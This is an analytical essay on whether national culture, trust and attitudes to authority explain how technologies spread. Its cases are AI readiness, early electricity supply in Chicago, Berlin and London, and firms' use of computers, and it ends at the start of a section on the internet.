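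A readiness index measures how well a government has prepared for AI, not how much anyone uses it. A government can publish a strategy, train officials and pay for data centres while most of its offices carry on as before. The United States had the highest readiness score in 2024, but Microsoft estimates that a much smaller share of people use AI there than in France. Komatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the index mainly reflects preparedness, though it includes some indicators of adoption. They still describe individualism and long-term orientation as possible enablers of adoption.

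James Denford, Gregory Dawson and Kevin Desouza instead looked for combinations of traits across 33 countries, as they describe in *The hidden driver of AI success*, a summary from Queensland University of Technology. Half of Hofstede's dimensions mattered for AI readiness only in combination with others, and several different combinations went with high readiness. This is a sensible answer to the Singapore problem, but six dimensions, each either high or low, make 64 possible combinations, so at least 31 would have no country in them. They also report that culture predicts readiness far better than the ambition of a country's AI strategy does, but that ambition is a much weaker competing explanation than income.

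Evidence on people's actual choices is more limited. Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell (2026), in *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making*, gave 172 managers in seven countries short fictional cases in which AI tools could support a strategic decision. Managers in "tight" cultures, those with strict norms and little tolerance for breaking them, relied on AI more, and government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further. If this holds outside the fictional cases, the effect of deference on adoption depends on whether the authorities support the technology.

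The sample is small, with seven countries and about 25 managers in each, and the measure is in dispute. *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* (2025) reports that the main measure probably captures people's stereotypes of their compatriots, and that it is hard to separate from individualism. The effect may also depend on the product, since a manager can welcome an AI tool's forecast and still dislike a chatbot with a name and a face. *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services* draws on more than 12,000 product reviews and four experiments, and reports that consumers in tight cultures are less keen on AI services with human-like features because such services make them socially anxious.

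### Weaknesses of country comparisons

The three regression studies of ICT and AI that use Hofstede's scores disagree about which dimensions matter.

| Study | Outcome | Countries | Income or development included | Significant dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erumban and De Jong | ICT spending; computers per head | 42; 49 | Yes | Most, especially power distance and uncertainty avoidance |
| Kalu | ICT diffusion | 89 | Yes | Long-term orientation |
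| Komatsu and colleagues | Government AI readiness | 61 | No | Individualism and long-term orientation |

Some of this disagreement could be due to chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if it would arise less than 5% of the time without any real effect. If none of the six dimensions had any effect, a researcher who tested all six would still find at least one significant result about 26% of the time, assuming independent tests. Testing them against two outcomes, for twelve tests in total, raises that to 46%. The researcher can then easily come up with an explanation for whichever dimension was significant. Komatsu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by predicting the direction of each effect in advance, and two of their six predictions, on masculinity and indulgence, failed.

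Small samples are another problem. With 42 countries, a simple correlation must exceed about 0.30 to be statistically significant, and with seven it must exceed 0.75. Researchers therefore tend to miss weak but real effects and to overestimate those that reach significance.

Neighbouring countries are not independent cases. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have closely related languages, a Lutheran past and much trade with one another, but a regression counts them as three separate tests of whether low uncertainty avoidance speeds up adoption. Copying every row of a dataset adds no information but shrinks the reported margin of error by about 29%, and near-copies also shrink it, though by less. Technologies also spread across borders. Later marketing research found that a product's take-off in one country influences its take-off in others, more strongly between countries that are close geographically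 and economically, though not necessarily culturally. Spolaore and Wacziarg face a similar problem because their 10,585 pairs are all the possible pairs of 146 countries, so each country appears in many pairs. They correct their margins of error for this.

The age of the IBM surveys is partly an advantage, because staff who answered in 1970 could not have been influenced by the personal computer. But using the same answers to explain government AI policy in 2024 assumes that countries' cultural scores have kept the same relative positions for half a century. The surveys' age also doesn't rule out income as an explanation, since most countries that were rich in 1970 are still rich.

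### Migrants and multinational companies

Studies of migrants try to isolate culture by comparing people who live under the same laws and prices but whose families came from different countries. In *Culture* (2009), Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli found that American-born women with immigrant parents worked more if women in their parents' country of origin had been more likely to work in 1950. A similar study of technology might compare computer ownership among the children of Danish and Greek immigrants in Chicago. If the gap between the two groups matched the gap between Denmark and Greece, American tariffs and telephone companies could not explain it.

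Such a comparison still would not isolate culture completely. Parents pass on money, schooling and contacts as well as values, and researchers can measure these only in part. Emigrants may also be more willing to take risks than the neighbours they leave behind, which could bias a study of attitudes to risk. Finally, the design captures only the effect of attitudes on private choices. A study of Greek Americans, for example, would miss any influence of Greek attitudes on regulators in Greece.

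Surveys within one multinational hold the employer constant instead. Hofstede's original study did this by comparing IBM staff who did similar jobs but had grown up in different countries. Yet their surroundings also differed. An IBM post in a poor country around 1970 paid far better than most local work, so the staff there were probably less typical of their compatriots than IBM's staff in Sweden were of Swedes. An employee's nervousness at work could also depend on institutions, such as how easily the law allowed dismissal.

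The reverse design compares the branches of companies from different countries within a single host country. *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, used it to study American multinationals. All the branches face the same labour law, customers and electricity prices. But a parent company sends its branches software, money and management manuals, so a difference between American-owned and other branches may come from company practice more than national attitudes.

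## Authority over the power supply: electricity in Chicago, Berlin and London

An electricity company has to run cables under or over public streets, so local officials can delay or block it. The early power industry is therefore a good place to look for effects of attitudes to authority. The best-known comparison, historian Thomas Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983), covers Chicago, Berlin and London between 1880 and 1930.

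Engineers in the three cities could buy much the same equipment, but Chicago and Berlin came to rely on a few large power stations while London had many small ones. Hughes called such regional differences technological style. He titled his Chicago chapter "The Dominance of Technology", the Berlin one "The Coordination of Technology and Politics" and the London one "The Primacy of Politics". *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), an essay on the book, lists local government boundaries, the interests of large customers and cultural attitudes among his explanations. The comparison supports a cultural explanation only if attitudes had effects that the boundaries and customers' interests cannot explain.

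### Chicago: a private monopoly under state regulation

Samuel Insull, the Englishman who built Chicago's system, had been Thomas Edison's secretary before he took over a small Chicago utility in 1892. *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of Hughes's later book *American Genesis*, describes how he absorbed about twenty competitors within three decades to form Commonwealth Edison, which had a monopoly on the city's electricity supply.

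Insull's business method followed from the difficulty of storing electricity. A utility needs enough generators for its busiest hour, and it pays interest on them the rest of the time too. Suppose a 1,000-kilowatt station costs $30,000 a year in interest. If it sells a fifth of what it could generate, or 1.75 million kilowatt-hours a year, it must earn 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour just to cover the interest. If it sells two fifths, 0.86 cents is enough. Insull therefore cut prices repeatedly to win more customers, and he wanted trams, factories and household appliances on his network as well as lamps.

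Insull also installed steam turbines, which generated power more cheaply but in such large amounts that each station had to serve a bigger area. He used his political influence in Chicago to enlarge his company's franchise, then called for the state to regulate utilities in place of cities and counties. State regulation allowed his network to spread beyond the city. According to the history blog After the American Century, state boards regulated American utilities because people at the time considered them "natural monopolies", businesses in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. A company could keep its monopoly as long as it accepted supervision of its prices.

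This bargain probably did more to extend Insull's monopoly than to create it. Commonwealth Edison already had a reputation as the world's leading utility by 1910, and Illinois did not set up its state commission until 1914.

Hughes also offers a cultural explanation, connecting Insull's low prices with an American commitment to economic democracy. In Europe, by contrast, he says manufacturers and utilities expected high profits on small sales. Insull liked to show charts comparing London's high prices and low output with Chicago's low prices and high output. But any utility with idle generators has a financial reason to cut its prices, even if its owner has no commitment to economic democracy. The charts also don't explain why London's utilities did not see the same opportunity.

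### Berlin: a private company under contract to the city

Berlin signed a contract with a private company founded by the industrialist Emil Rathenau. The contract let the company lay cables under the streets and gave the city a share of the revenue. The city bought the business in 1915. According to *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025), a study of early British electrification, Rathenau had little capital but concentrated on making his first lighting company profitable, using reliable equipment from the established manufacturer Siemens & Halske. His firm, later called AEG, then looked for uses beyond lighting and quickly licensed the American electric tram system that had first succeeded in Richmond, Virginia, in 1888.

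The Berlin utility sold mainly to large factories and transport companies, and took little interest in poorer households. Its relationship with public authority was also quite different from Insull's, since Berlin's council was its landlord, partner and eventual owner. Yet Berlin and Chicago both ended up with a few large stations. In each city a single company could plan for the whole city, which may have mattered more than whether the public trusted businessmen or officials to run the supply.

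### London and the Electric Lighting Act of 1882

British law made such a company very hard to create. Parliament had seen gas companies exploit their local monopolies, and it drafted the Electric Lighting Act of 1882 on the assumption that local authorities would eventually supply electricity themselves. Since councils were reluctant to risk ratepayers' money on a new technology, the Act let private companies start first. After 21 years, the council had the right to buy a company's system for the second-hand value of the equipment, paying nothing for the profitable business the company had built up.

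This rule could deter investment, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a company spent £100 on equipment, needed a return of 8% a year, and expected the council to pay £20 for the equipment at the end. The equipment would have to earn about £9.60 a year over 21 years, compared with £8.30 over 42 years. The rule was harsher on later additions, because the 21 years ran from the company's original permission. A £100 cable laid with only six years left, and with a second-hand value of £50, would have to earn nearly £15 a year. A company therefore had the least reason to expand near the end of its term, when it had the most experience of running its system.

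Councils could also obstruct a company without buying it, because they could turn a private applicant away and were not then obliged to supply electricity themselves. Brighton's council obtained permission to supply the town in 1883 but did not use it, while a private company sold electricity there without official approval. When the Board of Trade, the responsible ministry, threatened to revoke the unused permission, the council set up a rival supply. The two competed expensively for more than three years before the council bought the company in 1894.

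In 1888, Parliament extended the 21 years to 42 and reduced the councils' power to obstruct. Investors had expected the change, and British electrical firms raised £635,000 in 1887, seven times as much as in 1886.

### The crash of 1882 as a rival explanation

A financial crash hit the industry in the year the Act passed, so the recovery alone doesn't show that the Act caused the delay. During 1882, 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million from the British public, whereas Edison raised only about £370,000 before 1886. Almost half of the British money went to the Anglo-American Brush company and sixteen firms that had bought rights to its arc lamps. In August, when the Act passed, Brush's directors paid out the cash from these sales as a special dividend and awarded themselves bonuses. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. Share prices collapsed,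 and in 1883 electrical firms raised only £171,000.

Kennedy and Delargy consider the crash the main reason for Britain's delay. The country's electrical engineering firms lost access to capital and stopped experimenting, so when large-scale supply began in 1888, Britain had few competent manufacturers to support it. They also point out that determined companies could get round the Act. The Liverpool Electric Supply Company ran its cables over rooftops, which didn't require the council's permission. In 1896 the council paid £405,000 for the business, and its shareholders earned 9.3% a year over its lifetime.

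Kennedy and Delargy conclude that investors' fears of compulsory purchase were misguided, because 17 companies that councils bought had an average return of 11.1%. But twelve of the 17 companies started after the 1888 amendment, so their returns are weak evidence about the original terms. Only one of them, in Winchester, sold under compulsion, so the second-hand valuation was hardly ever tested. Investors in 1883 could not have known that councils would pay generously. The Act probably deterred some of them, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the crash.

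The crash fits poorly with arguments like Robert Atkinson's that the English elite never fully accepted industry. In 1882, British investors were more willing to fund electricity than investors anywhere else. They became wary because company directors had misled them.

Kennedy and Delargy also suggest that Britain's local regulation was too uniform, and that the amount of power left to local government was not the whole problem. Local authorities in the United States and Germany, both federal countries, regulated electricity too, but each set its own terms, so entrepreneurs could find a willing city and others could copy what worked. Parliament instead gave every British council the same powers to obstruct before anyone knew how the industry would develop.

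### Small systems and the national grid

According to the London Museum's *When did London get electricity?*, 65 authorities were running 70 power stations in London by around 1910. Councils in the west of the city tended to license private companies, while those in the east generated their own supply. A 1914 newspaper report, *Electricity in London*, reported 40 different systems of generation.

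These differences mattered because alternating current reverses direction many times a second, and two networks can share it directly only if their currents reverse in step. Bloomfield (2024) records in *British Electricity History* that in 1899 the current ran at 60 cycles a second in Wakefield, 80 in Halifax and 100 in Huddersfield, so none of these West Yorkshire towns could borrow power from another when its own generators failed. Other towns in the area had chosen direct current, which early systems could send no more than about a mile and a half. In 1925/26, Britain still generated electricity at 14 frequencies.

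In 1904 a private firm, the Yorkshire Electric Power Company, opened a large station that could supply the whole region more cheaply than each town could supply itself. But existing councils and companies had secured a clause in the law that let them opt out of any larger system, and most of the councils refused to buy the new company's power until the First World War. Only towns without their own generators readily became customers. By the end of 1908, the company had spent 22% of its capital on its formation and its Act of Parliament, and 33% on the power station.

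In London, companies and councils blocked one another's schemes. The London County Council defeated a private scheme for unified supply in 1905. The companies defeated the council's own schemes in 1906 and 1907, and another private scheme failed in 1908. In 1914, the consulting engineers Merz and McLellan advised the council that large new power stations down the Thames could cut the cost of generating power by at least 20%. They proposed that the council own the system and let the companies run it, an arrangement similar to Berlin's.

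War did more than such reports to change policy. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* describes how energy shortages led governments to fund and connect large power stations, and how both Britain and Germany passed laws in 1919 to link their networks. The German law also called for nationalisation. Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, argues that British governments promoted electrification largely to secure the country's energy supply, whereas earlier histories stressed economic efficiency. If so, British policy changed because of a shock that other countries also experienced, and the war may also have changed attitudes to the state.

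The Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 created the Central Electricity Board, a public body, to build a national high-voltage grid. *London Electricity Hub of Britain* (Bloomfield, 2024) describes disagreement even among members of Parliament with interests in the industry. George Balfour, who had founded one of the largest groups of electricity companies, said that private firms could achieve much the same, while the consulting engineer Philip Dawson supported the Act. Residents objected to the lines crossing the countryside, and the Minister of Transport settled the disputes after public inquiries. By 1934 the grid connected all the major power stations.

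The Act succeeded partly because it let the councils go on selling electricity to their own customers, as the private companies also did. Britain had 666 suppliers in 1931 and still had about 560 in 1948, when the state took over all of them.

### GOELRO and central planning

The Soviet government had no independent councils to negotiate with. In 1920 its State Commission for the Electrification of Russia (GOELRO) planned 30 large regional power stations, to be built within 10 to 15 years. The target was 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, compared with about 2 billion in 1913. According to official Soviet statistics, output was 8.4 billion in 1930 and 10.7 billion in 1931, so the country passed the target after about eleven years.

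This growth was impressive, but it began from a very low level after years of war, and Soviet planners relied heavily on foreign equipment. In 1931 output was about 67 kilowatt-hours per head for a population of roughly 160 million, less than the 77 per head that Britain's fragmented industry had supplied in 1919. The plan shows that a strong central authority could build quickly. It is poor evidence about popular attitudes, because Soviet citizens had little say in what the state built.

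### Fear of electricity

Fear of electricity does not seem to have determined which countries adopted it first. In October 1889, a crowd in Manhattan watched the lineman John Feeks die on overhead wires, and the city sent crews to cut down unsafe lines. Americans had good reason to be afraid, yet the United States electrified faster than Britain. Their fear affected where companies could put wires more than whether people wanted electric light.

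British customers who could afford incandescent lamps preferred them to gas partly because electric light was safer and cleaner. The caution that slowed electrification in Britain was mostly financial, as councils worried about ratepayers' money and investors remembered the crash.

### What economic conditions explain

Competition from gas is the most obvious economic explanation for Britain's slow start, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Chicago also had a large gas company, which eventually became part of Insull's empire. Kennedy and Delargy report that the number of British gas customers tripled between 1890 and 1914, helped by coin-operated meters that let poorer households pay as they went. An improved gas lamp of 1892 also narrowed electricity's advantage.

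Coal was cheap in Britain, and British mills had invested heavily in steam engines. By David's argument about factory layout, their owners would have had little reason to rebuild for electric motors until the old plant wore out. This could explain slow electrification in the textile towns, but it is less useful for London, where suppliers concentrated on hotels, public buildings and wealthy homes.

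London was much larger than Chicago or Berlin, so large stations should have paid off there sooner, but its population lived under dozens of separate supply authorities. Berlin's industrial structure probably helped electrification there, because factories use power in the daytime, when lamps are off. Electricity supply may also have affected industry. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* reports Hughes's view that London's lack of a large-scale, rational supply held back its industry, while Chicago's industrial output grew rapidly.

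The 20% saving in generation costs that Merz and McLellan expected gives a rough idea of what fragmentation cost London. A saving of that size would not have turned electricity from a luxury into something every household bought. However, the engineers expected much larger savings as demand grew, and cheaper power would itself have raised demand.

By Bloomfield's figures, electricity use across Britain rose sharply after the government intervened. Use per head was 1 kilowatt-hour in 1895, 50 in 1915, 76 in 1920 and 747 in 1947. The number of customers grew slightly faster than use per head between 1920 and 1947, from about 1 million to 11.9 million, so most of the growth came from connecting new customers. The grid was only one cause, since appliances improved and builders wired new houses during the same years. Still, a tenfold rise in use per head within one generation is hard to attribute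 to national character, which should change slowly.

### How much is left for culture

Differences within Britain are a further problem for a national explanation. Bloomfield lists when seven British towns, each with around 25,000 inhabitants or fewer in 1891, first had a public electricity supply. Leamington Spa's started in 1887, Peterborough's in 1900 and Workington's in 1925. The 38-year gap between the first and last is nearly twice the 21-year standard deviation of the estimated lags between countries. Bloomfield presumably chose the towns to illustrate the contrast, so the typical gap was probably smaller, but they all had the same Parliament and broadly the same national culture.

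Newcastle is another exception. Its electricity company operated under the same laws as every other British supplier, but it built an advanced regional network that used alternating current to power factories. Kennedy and Delargy attribute this to an unusual group of related families, who had influence in both the council and local industry and included gifted engineers. A national attitude to authority cannot explain why Newcastle succeeded and London did not.

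The strongest case for the influence of culture concerns the rules on electricity supply. Parliament chose to make councils the eventual owners of the supply, and it kept protecting their independence long after engineers had shown the disadvantages. British respect for local self-government probably contributed, as did experience of gas monopolies and the votes of MPs who had interests at stake. The surviving evidence does not show how much each of these mattered.

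Once the rules existed, they could still have effects without the attitudes that had produced them. Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way a large system becomes hard to change after engineers have trained for it, factories have tooled up for it and investors have put money into it. In West Yorkshire, the technology for a regional supply was ready in 1904, but integration took another forty years and required nationalisation. The last remnants of the 1882 Act stayed in force until 1989.

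## Trust and delegation inside firms: the computer

A firm can buy a computer without a council's permission, so if attitudes to authority affect how computers spread, they probably do so inside the firm, through managers who decide how much their staff may do without asking. The argument is that computers pay off when a firm lets its staff reorganise their work around them, and that managers delegate such decisions more readily where people trust one another. Firms in trusting countries should therefore earn more from each computer, and so buy more of them.

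Retail banking illustrates the first step. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) describes how computing reduced the need for tellers, while personal computers let staff on the branch floor sell mortgages, loans and insurance, which branch managers had mostly sold before. But the same systems let regional managers monitor branches from a distance, and banks cut many branch managers. Computers can therefore make trust more valuable, but they can also replace it with supervision, which weakens the argument at this step.

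### Why trust should lead to delegation

Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, set out the second step as a model. A chief executive can train plant managers to solve problems themselves or have them refer problems upwards. Referrals use up the executive's time. Delegation costs training, and a manager may do the wrong thing, such as taking a bribe to buy overpriced equipment. In simplified notation:

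profit = n × [1 − p(1 − t) − c], where n = 1 / [(1 − p)h]

Here p is the share of a plant's problems that its manager handles, and t, which stands for trust, is the share of those he handles properly. c is the cost of wages and training per plant, relative to the output of a plant where nothing goes wrong. n is the number of plants, and h is the fraction of the executive's time needed to solve all of one plant's problems.

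Suppose h is one half. The executive then has time for 10 plants if managers handle 80% of problems, and for 20 if they handle 90%. Suppose also that the extra training raises the cost per plant from 0.50 to 0.54. If managers handle 90% of delegated problems properly, profit is 4.2 with 10 plants and 7.4 with 20. If they handle only 55% properly, profit is 1.4 with 10 plants and 1.1 with 20, so the executive does better to keep more decisions. Trust therefore increases delegation and, by freeing the executive's time, allows larger firms.

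### American-owned establishments in Britain

The best evidence on the first step comes from the difference in productivity growth between the United States and Europe. Growth in American output per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 1980–1995 to 2.2% in 1995–2006, while in Europe it fell from 2.3% to 1.4%. Europe kept up in the industries that make information technology (IT) but not in those that use it heavily, such as retail and wholesale. Yet firms everywhere could buy computers at similar prices. Either something about the United States helped firms use computers, or American firms managed them differently.

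To separate the two, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen studied American firms abroad. Their British data cover more than 11,000 establishments between 1995 and 2003, about 8% of them American-owned and 31% owned by other foreign multinationals. In 2001, American-owned establishments had 52% more IT capital per worker than their industry's average, and other foreign-owned ones had 20% more.

American-owned establishments also got more out of IT. In the industries that use IT intensively, 10% more IT capital went with about 0.5% more output per worker in American-owned establishments and about 0.1% more in the others. These estimates compare each establishment with itself over time. In the remaining industries, ownership made no clear difference. The economists' coefficients imply gains of 3.5% and 0.9% from doubling IT capital, though they report these as 4.9% and 1.2% as a shorthand.

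IT capital per hour worked was growing by about 22% a year. At that rate, the American advantage in using IT would add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth in IT-intensive industries. These industries employ about half of all workers, so the gain for the whole economy would be 0.4 points. American productivity growth exceeded Europe's by at least 0.8 points a year, so better use of IT could explain about half of the gap.

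### What the comparison rules out

All these establishments shared the same laws, customers and labour market, so British regulation or schooling cannot by itself explain why the American-owned ones earned more from IT than the others. Nor can British attitudes, which most of the staff presumably shared.

The takeover data give no sign that American companies simply bought the British establishments that already used computers best. Before an American company took over, an establishment's return on IT was no higher than that of establishments bought by others, and the point estimate was lower. The higher return appeared two and three years after the takeover but not in the first year, which is consistent with new owners needing time to reorganise work. The evidence is thin, because it rests on 261 observations before takeovers and 1,006 after them, and the change in the American advantage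 after takeover is significant only at the 10% level.

Bloom and colleagues also tested whether American companies did better because they were larger worldwide and could spread the cost of software over more branches. The parent company's size made no difference to the return on IT, and the American advantage remained after they added a measure of software. Distance did not explain the advantage either. If it arose because only the best distant firms set up in Britain, multinationals from elsewhere outside Europe, such as Japanese ones, should have had it too, but they did not.

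The remaining explanation is something that American companies bring with them. It could reflect American attitudes to work and authority, but could equally come from fierce competition at home, business schools or the freedom to dismiss staff under American law.

### Management as the missing ingredient

To find out what American companies brought, the economists combined data on computers and company accounts with interviews about management at 720 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and Britain. Interviewers scored "people management" by asking how firms hired, rewarded and promoted staff and dealt with poor performers. They asked for examples of actual practice, and managers did not know they were being scored. American firms scored over half a standard deviation above firms elsewhere, and American subsidiaries in Europe also scored well.

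Firms with higher people management scores gained more from computers. For a firm with an average score, the elasticity of sales per worker with respect to computers per worker was 0.143, so 10% more computers per worker went with about 1.4% more sales per worker. A score one standard deviation higher added 0.145, about doubling the elasticity. When the economists allowed for this effect, the extra return for American-owned firms fell from 0.179 to 0.078 and was no longer statistically significant. The share of graduates among employees did not explain the result, and scores for other kinds of management, such as setting targets, had weaker effects.

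People management differs from delegation, however, because a company can dismiss poor performers and pay large bonuses while headquarters makes every important decision. The economists chose these questions partly because theory suggests that firms should reward results and delegate when nobody yet knows the best use of a new technology. Their main test, though, concerns rewards. In separate work they found what they call suggestive evidence that IT raises productivity more in decentralised firms.

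The management scores also explain the use of computers less well than they explain the return on them. In the equation for computers per worker, the coefficient for American-owned firms fell only from 0.260 to 0.215 once people management was included. People management therefore accounts for about a sixth of these firms' extra computers, a small part of the adoption gap that the trust argument is meant to explain.

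### Trust and delegation in twelve countries

The evidence that trust increases delegation is stronger. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in the United States, Europe and Asia, with 100 to 5,000 workers each. They asked how much a manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and marketing. A manager scored 4 out of 5 on a question if headquarters had to sign off but had never refused, and 3 if about 80% of requests succeeded. Bloom and colleagues averaged the answers into one index and compared it with generalised trust in the region where each firm had its headquarters.

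A one-standard-deviation increase in trust (12 percentage points) was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more delegation. Controlling for country, industry, firm size and workers' education halved the effect to 0.07. Moving from Assam in India, where 13% of people said that most people can be trusted, to Norrland in Sweden, where 76% did, would raise delegation by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was clear only where the chief executive worked at a different site from the plant. The theory predicts this, because an executive on site can check what managers do.

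Comparing regions within a country rules out national law as an explanation, but trusting regions might differ in other ways. The economists therefore studied foreign subsidiaries, including 422 for which European surveys had measured how much people in the parent's country trusted people in the subsidiary's. They controlled for everything constant about either country, leaving only the relationship between the two. A French company, for example, tends to give more freedom to a subsidiary in Belgium, which the French trust, than to one in Britain, which they trust less. When the share of people who trusted the other country "a lot" was 10 percentage points higher, delegation was about 0.17 of a standard deviation higher.

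Successful delegation might itself create trust between two countries, so the economists also estimated the effect using only the part of trust that religious similarity predicts, and found a larger effect. They had to assume that religious similarity affects delegation only through trust. Shared religion might also make managers easier to understand or their customs more familiar, though the result held after controlling for distance, common language, colonial ties and legal origin.

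Few studies of culture and technology establish so carefully that shared attitudes affect how firms work, but these effects are small. Only about 15% of the variation in delegation lies between countries, and about 81% between firms in the same country and industry.

If delegation increased the return on computers as much as people management did, which is probably too generous an assumption, a rough calculation suggests that one standard deviation more trust would raise the elasticity from 0.143 to between 0.153 and 0.165. American ownership added 0.179, more than eight times as much. The calculation also extrapolates from factories, whereas much of the American gain from computers came from shops, wholesalers and business services.

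### Schooling and computer imports

The rival explanation is that countries adopt computers when enough people have the education to use them. Caselli and Coleman (2001) tested this in *Cross-Country Technology Diffusion*, using data at five-year intervals from 1970 to 1990, when computers were first spreading. Because most countries made no computers, Caselli and Coleman used imports of computer equipment per worker to measure investment in computers. Their regressions cover between about 40 and 90 countries and control for income, total investment, trade, the protection of property, and the size of government and agriculture.

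In the full sample, each extra percentage point of the labour force with more than primary schooling was associated with roughly 1% more computer investment per worker. Among countries that exported no computers, where imports are the most reliable measure of that investment, the increase was as large as 5%. In the full sample, countries that imported 10% more manufactured goods per worker from rich countries invested about 6% more in computers, perhaps because goods and business contacts spread knowledge of how to use them. Speaking English had no separate effect.

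The smaller estimate for schooling leaves much of the difference between countries in computer investment unexplained. It implies that a country would invest about 35% more per worker if the share of its workers educated beyond primary level were 30 percentage points higher, but in 1990 a one-standard-deviation difference between countries was tenfold. At 5% per point, the same 30 points would multiply investment by about four and a half.

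Caselli and Coleman also report that hardly any of their explanatory variables remain statistically significant when they allow each country its own fixed level of computer investment. The evidence for schooling therefore comes mainly from persistent differences between countries. Trust is also persistent, and they did not include it, so the apparent effect of schooling could be due to trust or to the institutions that go with it. But their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that attitudes made schooling unimportant.

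### Japan's electronics and America's computers

Ding (2021) gives a more specific version of the skills explanation for why the United States stayed ahead of Japan. In his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, he argues that a country gains most from a general purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, rather than by dominating the industry that makes it. This depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to banks, shops and factories than on a few brilliant inventors.

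In the 1980s Japan seemed about to overtake the United States in electronics. Its firms held 76% of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip, and American firms lost market share in 35 of 37 categories of electronics between 1984 and 1990. By 1990 Japan's share of world computer production had passed America's. Many American officials and academics urged their country to copy Japan's large business groups or its powerful trade ministry.

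Yet the United States widened its lead over Japan in computer use during the 1990s, and South Korea also passed Japan. Productivity in the industries that produced IT grew at similar rates in the United States and Japan, but the industries that used IT diverged. Between the first and second halves of the decade, the yearly contribution of IT-using services to growth in output per worker rose from just over 0.2 to more than 1.2 percentage points in the United States and fell from just over 0.6 to under 0.2 in Japan. Japan spread computing through its economy after 2000, but by then it was at least five years behind.

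Ding attributes the delay to a chronic shortage of software engineers in Japan. He cites an estimate that 68% more new IT graduates and immigrants entered computing jobs in the United States than in Japan in 1995, and nearly three times as many in 2001.

The United States had slightly more than twice as many people as Japan, so these totals mean that in 1995 it was adding about a fifth fewer computing specialists per head. It was adding about a third more only around 2001. The American lead in new specialists per head therefore appeared after the gap in computer use had begun to widen. The United States may still have had a larger existing stock of engineers, but the growth in new ones could partly be a result of the boom, as students and immigrants went where the jobs were.

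Politics also affected the American supply of skilled workers. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review roundtable on the book that grew out of the thesis, includes a contribution by Daniel Drezner called "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". The American figures include holders of H-1B visas for skilled workers. Congress limits how many of these visas are issued, and it raised the limit sharply around 2000. A country can therefore acquire skills by changing its immigration rules, without first changing its schools or attitudes.

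Ding notes that Japan's failure to overtake the United States is only weak support for his theory, which concerns how technology helps one great power overtake another. Japan's long slump after property and share prices collapsed around 1990 may also have slowed investment in computers, but it does not explain as well why the shortfall was concentrated in industries that used IT.

### Trust, delegation and the use of computers

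Japan is also the hardest case for the trust explanation. The table gives approximate ranks for five large economies among the twelve countries in the delegation study, where 1 is the highest.

| Country | Generalised trust | Delegation to plant managers | People management |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Japan | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Britain | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Germany | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| France | 11 | 6 | 6 |

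The United States ranks first among the five countries on trust, delegation and management, and it had more IT capital per hour worked than Western Europe throughout 1980–2005, with no sign of the gap narrowing. All three could therefore help explain the American lead over Western Europe. But Japanese people answer the trust question much as Americans do, and more trustingly than Britons or Germans, so trust cannot explain why Japan fell behind the United States in computing.

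Delegation fits Japan better than trust does, but the link between the two is much weaker once Asian countries are included. Across the nine Western countries in the study, the rank correlation between trust and delegation is about 0.87. It falls to about 0.28 when Japan, China and India are added, because people there report fairly high trust but firms are centralised. The countries' ranks on delegation match their ranks on Hofstede's measure of power distance much better, which suggests that deference to superiors may matter more than trust in strangers.

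Institutions are another possible explanation. Japanese headquarters control hiring tightly because large firms expect to employ people for life, yet Japanese plant managers have more freedom over investment. A low delegation score can thus reflect an employment system as well as an attitude. Sweden is also an awkward case, because it ranks highest for both trust and delegation but only in the middle for people management, the measure that best predicted the return on computers.

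Skills explain the difference between the United States and Japan at least as well as trust does, but the per-head figures make the timing doubtful. Skills explain less of the British evidence, because American-owned firms there earned more from computers than other employers in the same labour market. Training and management probably work together, since a graduate with a computer can change little if her managers will not let her change how she works.

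### What the same reasoning implies for AI

In the delegation model, delegation becomes more profitable when plant managers can more easily learn to solve problems themselves. An AI tool that helps managers diagnose faults or value investments would make this learning easier, and firms that trust their managers should gain most from it. An AI tool that tracks staff and sends reports to headquarters would make trust less necessary, as the banks' monitoring systems did. High trust could therefore affect which AI tools firms choose without increasing how much AI they use.

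The AI user share measures only how many people use AI, so it cannot show such a difference. A study closer to the British one would compare output per worker at American-owned and other firms in one country that use the same AI products, before and after a change of owner. If management and delegation matter for AI as they seem to have mattered for computers, the gap should appear only after the new owners have had at least a year to reorganise the work.

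## State control of communication: the internet

A firm could use computers without the state's permission, but in the 1990s connecting them to other people's computers usually meant using a telephone network that the state owned or licensed. This gave authorities two kinds of influence over the internet. A telephone monopoly set the price of a connection and decided what people could attach to the line, whether or not the government feared the internet. Governments that feared free communication could also block the network, or allow it and control what people did there.

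A telephone monopoly affects internet use mainly through price. *The Digital Divide* (Milner 2006) lists three charges that mattered to dial-up users: the local phone call, the internet provider's fee, and the rent the provider paid for its lines. If a local call cost three cents a minute, an hour online every day would add $54 to the monthly phone bill. In Jordan, the government taxed access heavily and told its telephone monopoly to keep prices high. Around 2000, fewer than 30,000 of roughly five million Jordanians were online. High prices harm a network more than they harm most products, because each person who stays offline leaves the other users with fewer people to write to.

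### Minitel

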